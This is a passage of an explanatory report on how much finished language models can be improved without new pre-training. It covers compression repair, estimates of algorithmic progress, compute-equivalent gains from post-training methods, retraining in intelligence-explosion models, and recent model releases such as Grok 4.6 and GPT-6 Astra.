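Compressed models provide a direct test of the claim that later processing cannot recover discarded information. Quantisation, for example, stores each weight in fewer bits. Suppose this rounds a weight of 0.137 to 0.1. Any original value between 0.05 and 0.15 would give the same result, so the missing 0.037 cannot be worked out from the rounded weight alone. Someone who still has the original weight can find the difference by subtraction.

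EoRA, a repair method from 2024, uses that difference. If W is an original weight matrix and Ŵ its compressed version, the error is W − Ŵ. Storing the whole error would cancel much of the saving in memory, so EoRA stores an approximation of it as the product of two thin matrices, like the correction in LoRA, and runs this alongside the compressed weights. Someone who has only Ŵ cannot use the method, because calculating the error requires W.

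*Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs* (2026) added EoRA to models that had lost 40% of their size through a different kind of compression, which replaces weight matrices with thinner ones. The average test score rose by only 0.41 points, partly because the compression method already corrected some of its own errors. For Llama-3.2-3B, EoRA added 88 million weights, or about 3%.

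*GRAIL* (2026) repairs networks after engineers have removed or merged parts of a layer. It uses a small set of sample inputs to adjust the next layer's weights so that the block's output resembles the original output. The method needs no labels or further training and adds no weights, but it still takes its target from the original network.

New training data can also repair some of the damage. *ARA* (2025) compressed Llama 2-7B to 80% of its size, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. The table compares the model's average benchmark score with its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better).

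| Llama 2-7B | Benchmark average | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.79% | 5.47 | 7.26 |
| Compressed | 52.11% | 6.42 | 9.99 |
| Compressed and fine-tuned | 54.23% | 6.37 | 9.31 |

Fine-tuning recovered 79% of the lost benchmark score but only 5% of the lost performance at predicting Wikipedia text and 25% at predicting web text. The compressed model probably still had most of the skills that the benchmarks test, and fine-tuning made them usable again. Details that help predict encyclopaedia text were harder to restore. Some of this difference may not reflect lost information, because Alpaca's style differs from Wikipedia's and training on it could itself make Wikipedia text harder to predict.

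Restoring a fact that a base model has lost likewise requires the original training text or another source of that fact.

### Improvements that act through the training run

Engineers cannot improve a finished model just by replacing its optimiser, because the optimiser's effect is already spread across all the weights. McLeish and colleagues tested a late change of optimiser when they continued training TinyLlama. Muon reached only a slightly lower error than AdamW on the unconverted model, but it made a much larger difference to the looped model, whose training broke down under AdamW. A better optimiser can therefore help with the extra training that a conversion needs.

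Cleaner data also affects every step of training by changing what the model uses its limited capacity for. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) measured how much this has mattered by training small models from scratch with model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At the largest budget, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while the newest design and training recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, and Patel and Han suggest that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have more room for low-quality text.

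The owner of a finished model can continue pre-training on cleaner text, but the cleaning improves only the added tokens. In the earlier comparison of reasoning data in pre-training and fine-tuning, models trained on reasoning data from the start kept their lead. Similarly, continued training can switch a model to a new training objective, as in the conversions to diffusion models, but it cannot repeat the original run under that objective.

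Distillation, in which one model learns to match another's output probabilities, can transfer part of the benefit of a better-trained model. McLeish and colleagues describe how Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by removing parts of an 8-billion-weight model and then training what was left to imitate that model and a larger one. This training took 9 trillion tokens, three times as many as TinyLlama's whole pre-training, so distillation can take a lot of training, and it also requires a better model that has already been trained. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, argues that distillation explains most of the recent improvement in how cheaply models run at a given level of ability.

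### How much past progress could have been added later

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how quickly pre-training improved, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, this trend implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000. Ho and colleagues warn that they did not observe a gain this large directly. Their method also cannot separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data, and it excludes improvements made after pre-training.

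Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the gains to individual changes. They trained small models with and without each change and measured its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the older method would need for the same result. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated a gain of 3,360 times. They did not ask which changes engineers could make to a finished model, but their breakdown allows a rough answer. Each change's share of the gain is calculated on a logarithmic scale because the savings multiply.

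| Change | Compute saving | Share of total | Could engineers add it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers | 352 times | 72% | Not in practice, because it replaces most of the network |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% | Partly, by continuing pre-training |
| Mixtures of experts and smaller changes | 2.6 times | 12% | Partly, by upcycling |

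The second row refers to a change in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. More pre-training can make better use of such a model's weights, but the model remains larger and more expensive to run than it needed to be. In the third row, mixtures of experts account for a factor of about two. The rest of that row includes changes to optimisers and to the mathematical functions between layers, and the trained weights already reflect these changes.

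On this reading, about a quarter of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from changes that engineers could have added, at least in part, to a finished model. Both routes would have required substantial further pre-training. The rest would have required a new model or distillation from one.

The estimate of 352 is uncertain because it extrapolates a trend from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues in which the largest models had only 29 million weights. In those experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that a few such scale-dependent changes, together with better data, may explain most of the measured gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that an improvement of this kind helps only once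 a developer has enough training compute to use it. A short conversion run would therefore probably gain little from it.

The forum commenter on open models objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six changes and missed many that recent developers use. YaRN is one of the missing changes. It lengthens the context window, which would hardly affect their measure, the training compute needed to predict text. Speculative decoding does not affect that measure at all, because it changes neither the training nor the predictions. The breakdown therefore shows that engineers could have added little of the past progress in pre-training to already-trained models, but it leaves out the improvements that are easiest to add.

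## Survey estimates of what the gains are worth in training compute

Gundlach and colleagues measured the value of changes to pre-training by how much training compute they saved. A 2023 survey from Epoch AI, by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, had already used this measure for methods that improve a finished model. These methods are otherwise hard to compare, because it is unclear whether a gain of ten points on a maths test is worth more than a gain of five on a test of general knowledge.

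### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose a method raises the score of a model trained with compute C to what a model trained with compute mC would reach without the method. The method's compute-equivalent gain on that test is m. Ideally, every model compared makes the best possible use of its training compute.

In an invented example, ordinary models gain 12 points on a test for every tenfold increase in training compute. One of them scores 40%, and a better prompt raises this to 49%. The compute-equivalent gain is 10^(9/12), or about 5.6. In general,

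m = 10^(Δ/b),

where Δ is the improvement in points and b is the scaling slope, the number of points that ordinary models gain per tenfold increase in compute. With a slope of 30, the same nine points would be worth only twice the compute. With a slope of 3, they would be worth 1,000 times the compute.

Researchers can sometimes avoid estimating a slope. If a small model with the method beats a large model without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small model's. Many of the survey's figures are lower bounds of this kind. Davidson and colleagues worked from published scores and ran no experiments of their own.

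### The five categories and their costs

The survey divides the methods into five categories. The table gives one example of each, with the extra cost of using the model as a multiple of the original cost.

| Category | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Cost of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model that can call a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
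| Prompting | Examples that show the reasoning steps | About 9 on some maths tests | None | Up to 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores several sequences of actions | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 |
| Choosing among solutions | A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 | Over 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200 |
| Better fine-tuning data | Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on easier tests, over 67 on harder ones | 10% | 1 |

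According to Epoch AI's summary, some methods improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and the typical range is 5 to 30 times. Epoch AI estimates that the one-time compute needed to apply each method is under 10% of that used for pre-training, and often under 0.1%. Most methods did not increase the compute needed to run the model, but some increased it up to about 100 times. The verifier is an exception at 200 times, because the model writes 100 solutions and the verifier then reads them all.

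The survey estimates that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so a method that costs 0.1% of pre-training would cost about $50,000. Many more organisations can afford that than can train a leading model. These figures exclude human labour, which can be the larger expense.

### Three estimates step by step

Toolformer is a version of GPT-J, an open model with about 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use five tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train and GPT-3 about 3.1 × 10²³, so on these tests the fine-tuning was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. On question answering, Toolformer beat a different model trained with only seven times as much compute as GPT-J, and it did not clearly improve at translation.

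Toolformer and GPT-3 also differ in design and training data, which may account for part of the result. Much of the rest comes from outside information such as search results, so the figure of 20 does not mean that GPT-J contained the knowledge of a model trained with 20 times the compute.

The estimate for verification compares two sizes of GPT-3. A model attempted 7,500 maths problems 100 times each, and a copy was then fine-tuned to predict which solutions were correct. A model with 6 billion weights and this verifier beat one with 175 billion weights that was fine-tuned on the same problems but had no verifier. Both were pre-trained on 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of their training compute is roughly the ratio of their sizes. Davidson and colleagues give it as 26, although 175 divided by 6 is about 29.

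The saving applies only to training. At 200 times the usual compute per answer, the small model with its verifier uses about seven times as much per question as the large model does for one attempt.

A later method trained the verifier on human judgements of each step instead of only the final answer. This raised the score by 8 points, but no larger model offered a direct comparison, so Davidson and colleagues had to estimate a slope. With the older kind of verifier, a model with about 200 times more pre-training compute scored 72%, compared with 52% for the smaller one. If the score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, 8 of those 20 points correspond to

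200^(8/20) ≈ 8

times the compute. The estimate depends heavily on that one comparison. If 200 times the compute had added only 10 points, the same improvement would have been worth about 69 times the compute. The human judgements covered 800,000 steps, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

### Benchmarks, baselines and scale

The same method can be worth very different amounts of training compute on different tests. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, had a gain equivalent to more than 3,900 times the training compute when people judged how well it followed instructions, which is what its training rewarded. The gain was more than 130 times on three other language tests, and many tests showed no gain. For Minerva, the gain estimated from a fitted slope was 1,700 times on the MATH test and 5 times on GSM8K. Adding a majority vote raised the MATH gain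 to 1.2 million times and the GSM8K gain to 6 times. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these numbers implausibly high.

A very large estimate of equivalent training compute may mean only that extra compute hardly helps on that test. If larger models do no better, no amount of compute can match even a small improvement, so the improvement has no equivalent in training compute. The same is true for tasks that a model cannot attempt without tools, such as running a chemistry experiment.

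The estimates also depend on the choice of ordinary model. The figure of 9 for prompts that show reasoning steps comes from PaLM, where the prompts improved the version with 62 billion weights more than moving to the version with 540 billion did. But the largest PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, which made scaling up look less effective than it should have. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with models that probably had a better balance of size and training text. The gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation was meaningless. Most of these tests involved less mathematics than the original ones, which may also have lowered the estimates.

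A method's value can also change with the size of the model, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute instead of a fixed number. Suppose that ordinary models score 40% at some level of compute and gain 10 points with each tenfold increase, while models with the method score 50% and gain 20 points. An ordinary model needs 10 times the compute to match the method's 50%, but a model with the method can match the ordinary model's 40% with 3.2 times less compute. Both numbers are reasonable definitions of the gain, and they agree only if the method helps equally at every scale. At ten times the original compute, the first number rises to 100.

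*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, with the amount of reinforcement learning held fixed, models that predicted text better after pre-training also scored higher after reinforcement learning. The correlation between prediction error and final score was between −0.93 and −0.99, and it became stronger with more reinforcement learning. A gain measured on one base model may therefore be a poor predictor of the gain from the same training on another.

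Selection bias probably inflates the published gains. Researchers tend to publish methods that worked and report the tests where they worked best. They are also more likely to include a larger model for comparison if their method beats it, and the survey could calculate gains only where such comparisons existed.

### How gains combine

If gains multiplied, three methods that were each worth a 20-fold increase in training compute would together be worth an 8,000-fold increase. Davidson and colleagues suspected the total would be much lower when methods help with the same task, but they found few studies that tested methods both separately and together.

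In developing AlphaCode, its system for competitive programming, DeepMind added six improvements in turn to a model with a billion weights. Three of them raised the share of problems solved and three slightly lowered it. Overall, the share rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. A smaller model with all six improvements beat the original billion-weight model, which had used about six times as much training compute.

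In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate the total gain from post-training enhancements. They wrote an unfinished note, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, for the organisation SaferAI's work on risk assessment. They wanted to forecast how much more capable a published or stolen model could become as people found new ways to use it.

The survey first adjusted each gain to a hypothetical average task. For example, it estimated a web-browsing model's gain at 20 for question answering, judged browsing relevant to about two of five kinds of task, and counted the gain as 8. To combine two methods in the same category, it raised the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying. With a power of 1 the gains multiply fully, and with a power of 0 the method with the smaller gain adds nothing. Giving the model solved examples had a gain of 26,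 and asking for reasoning steps had a gain of 3. With a power of 0.5, their combined gain was 26 × √3, or about 45.

Across the five categories, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and gave each one less weight than the one before:

total = G₀ · G₁^0.6 · G₂^0.36 · G₃^0.216 · G₄^0.13.

The latest totals in their table are 169 for data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into about 45,000, whereas multiplying them would give about 860 million. Even the lower figure can't apply to every model and task if, as Lifland and colleagues argue, no later improvement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. That would limit the gain for GPT-2 on that task to less than 10,000.

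The constant of 0.6 is a judgement, and the forecast depends heavily on it. With 0.6, the total grew about tenfold per year between 2020 and 2023. A constant of 0.3 gives about fourfold growth per year, and 0.8 gives fortyfold. The calculation also mixes better methods with heavier use of computation, which makes progress at a fixed amount of computation look faster than it was, but it leaves out methods that nobody had measured in this way. Lifland and colleagues guess that these errors roughly cancel.

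Their best evidence that gains can multiply comes from HotpotQA. ReAct, a prompting method that alternates reasoning with actions such as searches, added 9 points to GPT-3.5's score. LATS added 39, and the two together added 49. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, as assumed, these gains are equivalent to about 4, 400 and 1,850 times as much compute. The combined figure is slightly higher than the product of the first two, 1,600. But under this assumption, compute gains multiply whenever the points add up, and points cannot keep adding up because no score can exceed 100%.

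Lifland and colleagues concluded that the available data were insufficient. They recommended applying many combinations of methods to one unchanged base model and tracking the scores without converting them into compute.

### Estimates since 2023

The survey's figures describe models from before 2024, and developers have since built some of its methods into training. Models trained this way keep the benefit, but there is less left to add afterwards. Most released models already follow instructions, so their owners cannot add InstructGPT's gain a second time. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps without a special prompt. Similarly, power sampling added little to a model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

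In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that reasoning training raised scores on three maths and science tests by as much as using roughly 10 times the pre-training compute would. For OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, the gain over GPT-4o on GPQA was equivalent to about 9 times the compute. The paper fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of earlier GPT models and used it to estimate how much compute would match o1's score. The extra training probably took less than 20% of the compute used to train the original model.

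The same analysis compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, to try to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. Training and thinking each contributed about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would be the product of a gain of about 3.2 times from each. Extended thinking also made the output 10 to 20 times as long. The comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

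Reasoning helped on most of the tests in Epoch AI's collection, but about a tenth showed essentially no improvement. Results were weak on tasks including guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction. This may be partly because automatic checkers work better for maths than for either of these tasks, although some tests with answers that are hard to check did improve.

Estimates of the yearly rate are less well supported. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training methods triple efficiency each year. In 2026, Epoch AI called the rate of post-training progress an open question and noted that Anthropic gave no reasoning for its figure.

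Epoch AI's best guess is that all software progress combined reduces the training compute needed for a given ability tenfold per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, reaches its higher figure by comparing the models that achieved each level of ability with the least training compute. Both figures include gains from training new models with better methods and data, so neither measures how quickly a single finished model could improve.

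### Whether retraining would slow AI-driven progress

Whether a gain needs a new training run matters most if AI systems take over AI research. The March 2025 Forethought note, also by Davidson, compares two versions of this scenario. Both begin just after a training run has produced AI that can do all AI research, with software improving about ten times as fast as today.

In one version, every better algorithm takes effect at once and all the compute goes into research. In the other, half the compute goes into research and half into continuous retraining. Better algorithms then make only new training more efficient, so at first they add little to the 100 days of training already completed. The model's effective training compute, which counts both computation and algorithmic efficiency, is 1.6 times the original after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200. Part of the delay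 comes from dividing the compute between research and retraining.

The table shows how many months pass before each version's equations go to infinity. The first column shows how many times software efficiency must double for the pace of progress to double, so a lower number means faster acceleration.

| Doublings needed | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
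|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process about three times as long if the first run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30. Forethought's lower estimate, a slowdown of about 20%, assumes developers shorten their training runs in advance. Suppose software efficiency must double five times for research to become twice as fast. A sixth doubling, which adds 20% to the total, would let developers train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time. If one doubling were enough to double the pace of research, the extra one would make acceleration take twice as long. The argument also requires that training can be spread across enough chips to finish sooner.

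Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) added this extra doubling to a larger simulation. The chance of compressing at least three years of AI progress into one was 57% with retraining and 56% without it. For ten years of progress, the figures were 19% and 17%. These differences are too small to matter, given how much of the simulation rests on guesses.

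The March model leaves out improvements in post-training and in the efficiency of running models. These improvements need no new pre-training run, so leaving them out inflates the estimated delay. Forethought notes that they could allow very fast progress without retraining.

A rough calculation suggests that the omission could be important. If post-training methods improved at Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold per year, sped up ten times to match the scenario, they would provide a 2.5-fold gain in about a month. In the model, retraining takes 100 days to provide the same gain. The calculation assumes that a gain on benchmarks makes AI systems equally better at research, which nobody has shown.

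It also assumes that researchers can keep improving the same base model. If the gains stopped after a few months, researchers would have to wait for the next training run to make further progress. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues left whether total post-training gains have a ceiling to future work, and the later estimates don't establish whether they do.

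## Released models and agents that improved on an unchanged base

Some developers have given an existing base model new post-training, or put a new scaffold around a frozen model, and measured the result. Both approaches reuse the most expensive part of a real system. The gains are harder to attribute to a particular change than in controlled experiments, because developers of commercial products usually change several things at once.

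### New post-training on an old base

The second version of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, kept most of the first version's pre-training, and its average score rose from 35 to 48. The Interconnects essay counts the last part of pre-training, when a model is trained on especially high-quality text, as post-training, so better text may explain some of the 13-point gain. The essay doesn't state how much extra compute was used. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that most of the improvements in Claude 3.6 (an informal name for the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 3.7 came from post-training, and that a bigger base model was still to come. This fits the assumption that the two models share a base, but does not confirm it.

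Grok 4.6 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), released in August 2026, is a much larger example. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a filing under EU rules, lists Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuning of Grok 4.5, developed from a saved copy of that model's weights. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) both give January 2026 as the cutoff for pre-training data.

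According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the model went through a longer stage of supplemental training before fine-tuning than Grok 4.5 had, with a better optimiser, engineering data and model-written material on reasoning and technical concepts. Grok 4.5 then wrote new fine-tuning examples, and automatic checks removed faulty ones. After fine-tuning, Grok 4.6 went through reinforcement learning on tasks that included office work, programming and computer-aided design.

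The table compares the two models at the same setting for how much they think before answering. Organisations other than SpaceXAI ran the tests.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (long software tasks) | 54.0% | 65.9% |
| APEX-Agents (banking, consulting and law) | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line tasks) | 15.7% | 26.0% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (code that maintainers would accept) | 56.6% | 61.3% |
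| Legal Agent Benchmark | 12.9% | 15.8% |
| APEX-SWE (software integration and diagnosis) | 53.6% | 56.4% |
| SWE-Marathon 1.1 (very long software tasks) | 29.4% | 31.9% |

The smaller gains could be measurement error. Grok 4.5 scored 51.2% on APEX-SWE in the July card and 53.6% in the August card, and the scores of three other models with unchanged settings moved by 3.8 to 6.1 points. On a test of computer-aided design, Grok 4.5's score fell from 88.1% in the July card to 83.7% in the August card. Grok 4.6 scored 87.8%, which is above Grok 4.5's August score but slightly below its July score. The gains of 10 to 12 points in the first three rows are harder to explain as measurement error.

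These gains don't measure how much ability Grok 4.5 already had. The supplemental training data included material generated as late as June 2026 and records of work in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Both could have taught the model things its base lacked. Neither the filing nor the announcement gives the amount of extra compute.

It is also unclear which weights SpaceXAI started from. The filing names the Grok 4.5 checkpoint, but the model card describes pre-training followed by supplemental training, so the company may have gone back to the base model and replaced Grok 4.5's later training instead of adding to it.

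### GPT-5 and the growth of post-training

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks. This suggests that post-training can replace a lot of pre-training, although GPT-5 is not known to have reused an earlier base.

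Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Reasoning training then changed the balance, because Epoch AI estimates that it improves a model roughly as much as using ten times the pre-training compute. In Epoch's example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind of post-training.

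Giving GPT-4.5 the same post-training as GPT-5 would have been harder. A larger model takes more time and compute to run through practice tasks, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments to make the methods work at that size. Epoch AI thinks competition left too little time for this, so OpenAI applied as much post-training as it could to a smaller model. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its development as a whole, including experiments, probably used more.

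Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that post-training compute could not keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year, because it would become a large share of total compute. If pre-training takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes one, tripling post-training raises the total only from 101 to 103. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would reach 100 units after eight months, and tripling it then would double the total from 200 to 400. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to train GPT-6 with far more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

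The prediction about GPT-6 appears to have been right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark described it as the company's largest-scale training run (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that it was the company's first model trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Bu Shuqing of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one.

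Clark also said that results on tests monitored during pre-training improved more from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra than from earlier models to Sol. This suggests that much of Astra's advantage came from the new base, although OpenAI also credits reinforcement learning.

The prediction about post-training is harder to check without knowing how much compute each stage used. A larger pre-training run would be expected if post-training had become too expensive to keep growing so quickly. But OpenAI was also adding many chips, and could have used them to train a larger base model even if post-training was still improving quickly.

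### An agent that rewrites its own software

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept a model's weights frozen and had an agent rewrite its own scaffold. The agent tries each change and measures the result, whereas the Gödel machine it is named after, a theoretical AI, changes itself only after proving that the change will help.

The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then worked as follows:

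1. The software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tested tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in Python projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. The search had added more precise tools for viewing and editing files. It had also changed the agent to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, so part of the gain comes from using more compute per task. The search took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, cost a significant amount in model usage fees.

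Keeping weaker agents helped, as keeping a varied pool of prompts did in reflective prompt search. The line of changes that led to the best agent included two that temporarily lowered the score, and a version that always modified its latest agent did worse. A version in which the first agent made all the changes also did worse. Its gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving themselves.

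Zhang and colleagues then tested the discovered scaffolds with other models and on other tasks. Polyglot is a set of problems in several programming languages.

| Test | Scaffold developed on | Model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
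| Polyglot | SWE-bench | – | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | – | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The same scaffold added 10 points to o3-mini's score and 40.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the first scaffold but 9.5 points better with the improved one, so testing with only the first would have missed the newer model's advantage.

Measuring the gain on the same tasks used to choose the best of many agents can exaggerate it. In a separate search on Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The transfers between benchmarks are a stricter test because each scaffold was tested on a benchmark its search never used. The scaffold developed on SWE-bench doubled the score on Polyglot, but the one developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score by an amount small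 enough to be due to chance.

On SWE-bench, the best agent roughly matched the leading open-source agent at the time but trailed the best private ones. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether a longer search would have closed the gap. They say the underlying model limits the system, and propose letting future versions of the system retrain the model too.

### Current models in different scaffolds

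Newer models also appear to depend on their scaffolds. The Grok 4.5 model card gives results for two versions of DeepSWE, one where each model used its developer's own scaffold and one where all the models used mini-swe-agent, a simple shared scaffold.

| Model | DeepSWE 1.0, developer's scaffold | DeepSWE 1.1, shared scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.1% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 67.0% |
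| Grok 4.5 | 62.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.8% | 59.0% |

Grok 4.5 lost nine points while the other three models gained about three each, possibly because Grok 4.5 relied more on its own scaffold. But the benchmark also changed, and a revision can affect models differently. Between two versions of SWE-Marathon, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 26.0% to 48.8%, while Grok 4.5's rose only from 29.0% to 29.4%. A clean comparison would run one model on the same tasks in several scaffolds, with the same budget for each.

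Help designed for one model can even make the next one perform worse. Brockman said that OpenAI had spent much of 2026 writing "skills", instructions that show a model how to do particular jobs at the company. He said these did Astra more harm than good, because it found better methods than the ones they prescribed. He gave no scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Developers often release a new model and a new scaffold together, which makes their effects hard to separate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model and an updated version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, together completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous combination. OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar problems, far above ordinary runs of other models. Franzen points out that Astra used OpenAI's own scaffold, while the other models could have had different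 setups. A month earlier, the chip company NVIDIA had reported 100% on the test's public problems with its own agent architecture.

### Which models share a base

Outsiders often cannot tell whether two releases share a base. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum for what developers should publish about their training data, and the resulting filings also list the earlier models on which a new one depends. These filings show that version numbers don't reliably indicate a shared base. Grok 4.6 builds on Grok 4.5, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) both state that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior one. That wording might still allow two products to share a base model that OpenAI never released.

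Many public summaries are missing. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the AI accountability research group AIAL, found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL notes that Sol might not need its own summary if it was built on Luna, but could not establish whether it was.

The same uncertainty applies to one of the fastest recent improvements. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, the new model scored 5.2 points higher at under a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

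The filing for GPT-6 Astra also covers later releases in the model's "lifecycle", which may include GPT-6.2. The short interval between the two releases fits further post-training on the same base, but OpenAI could also have started a separate pre-training run before releasing Astra.
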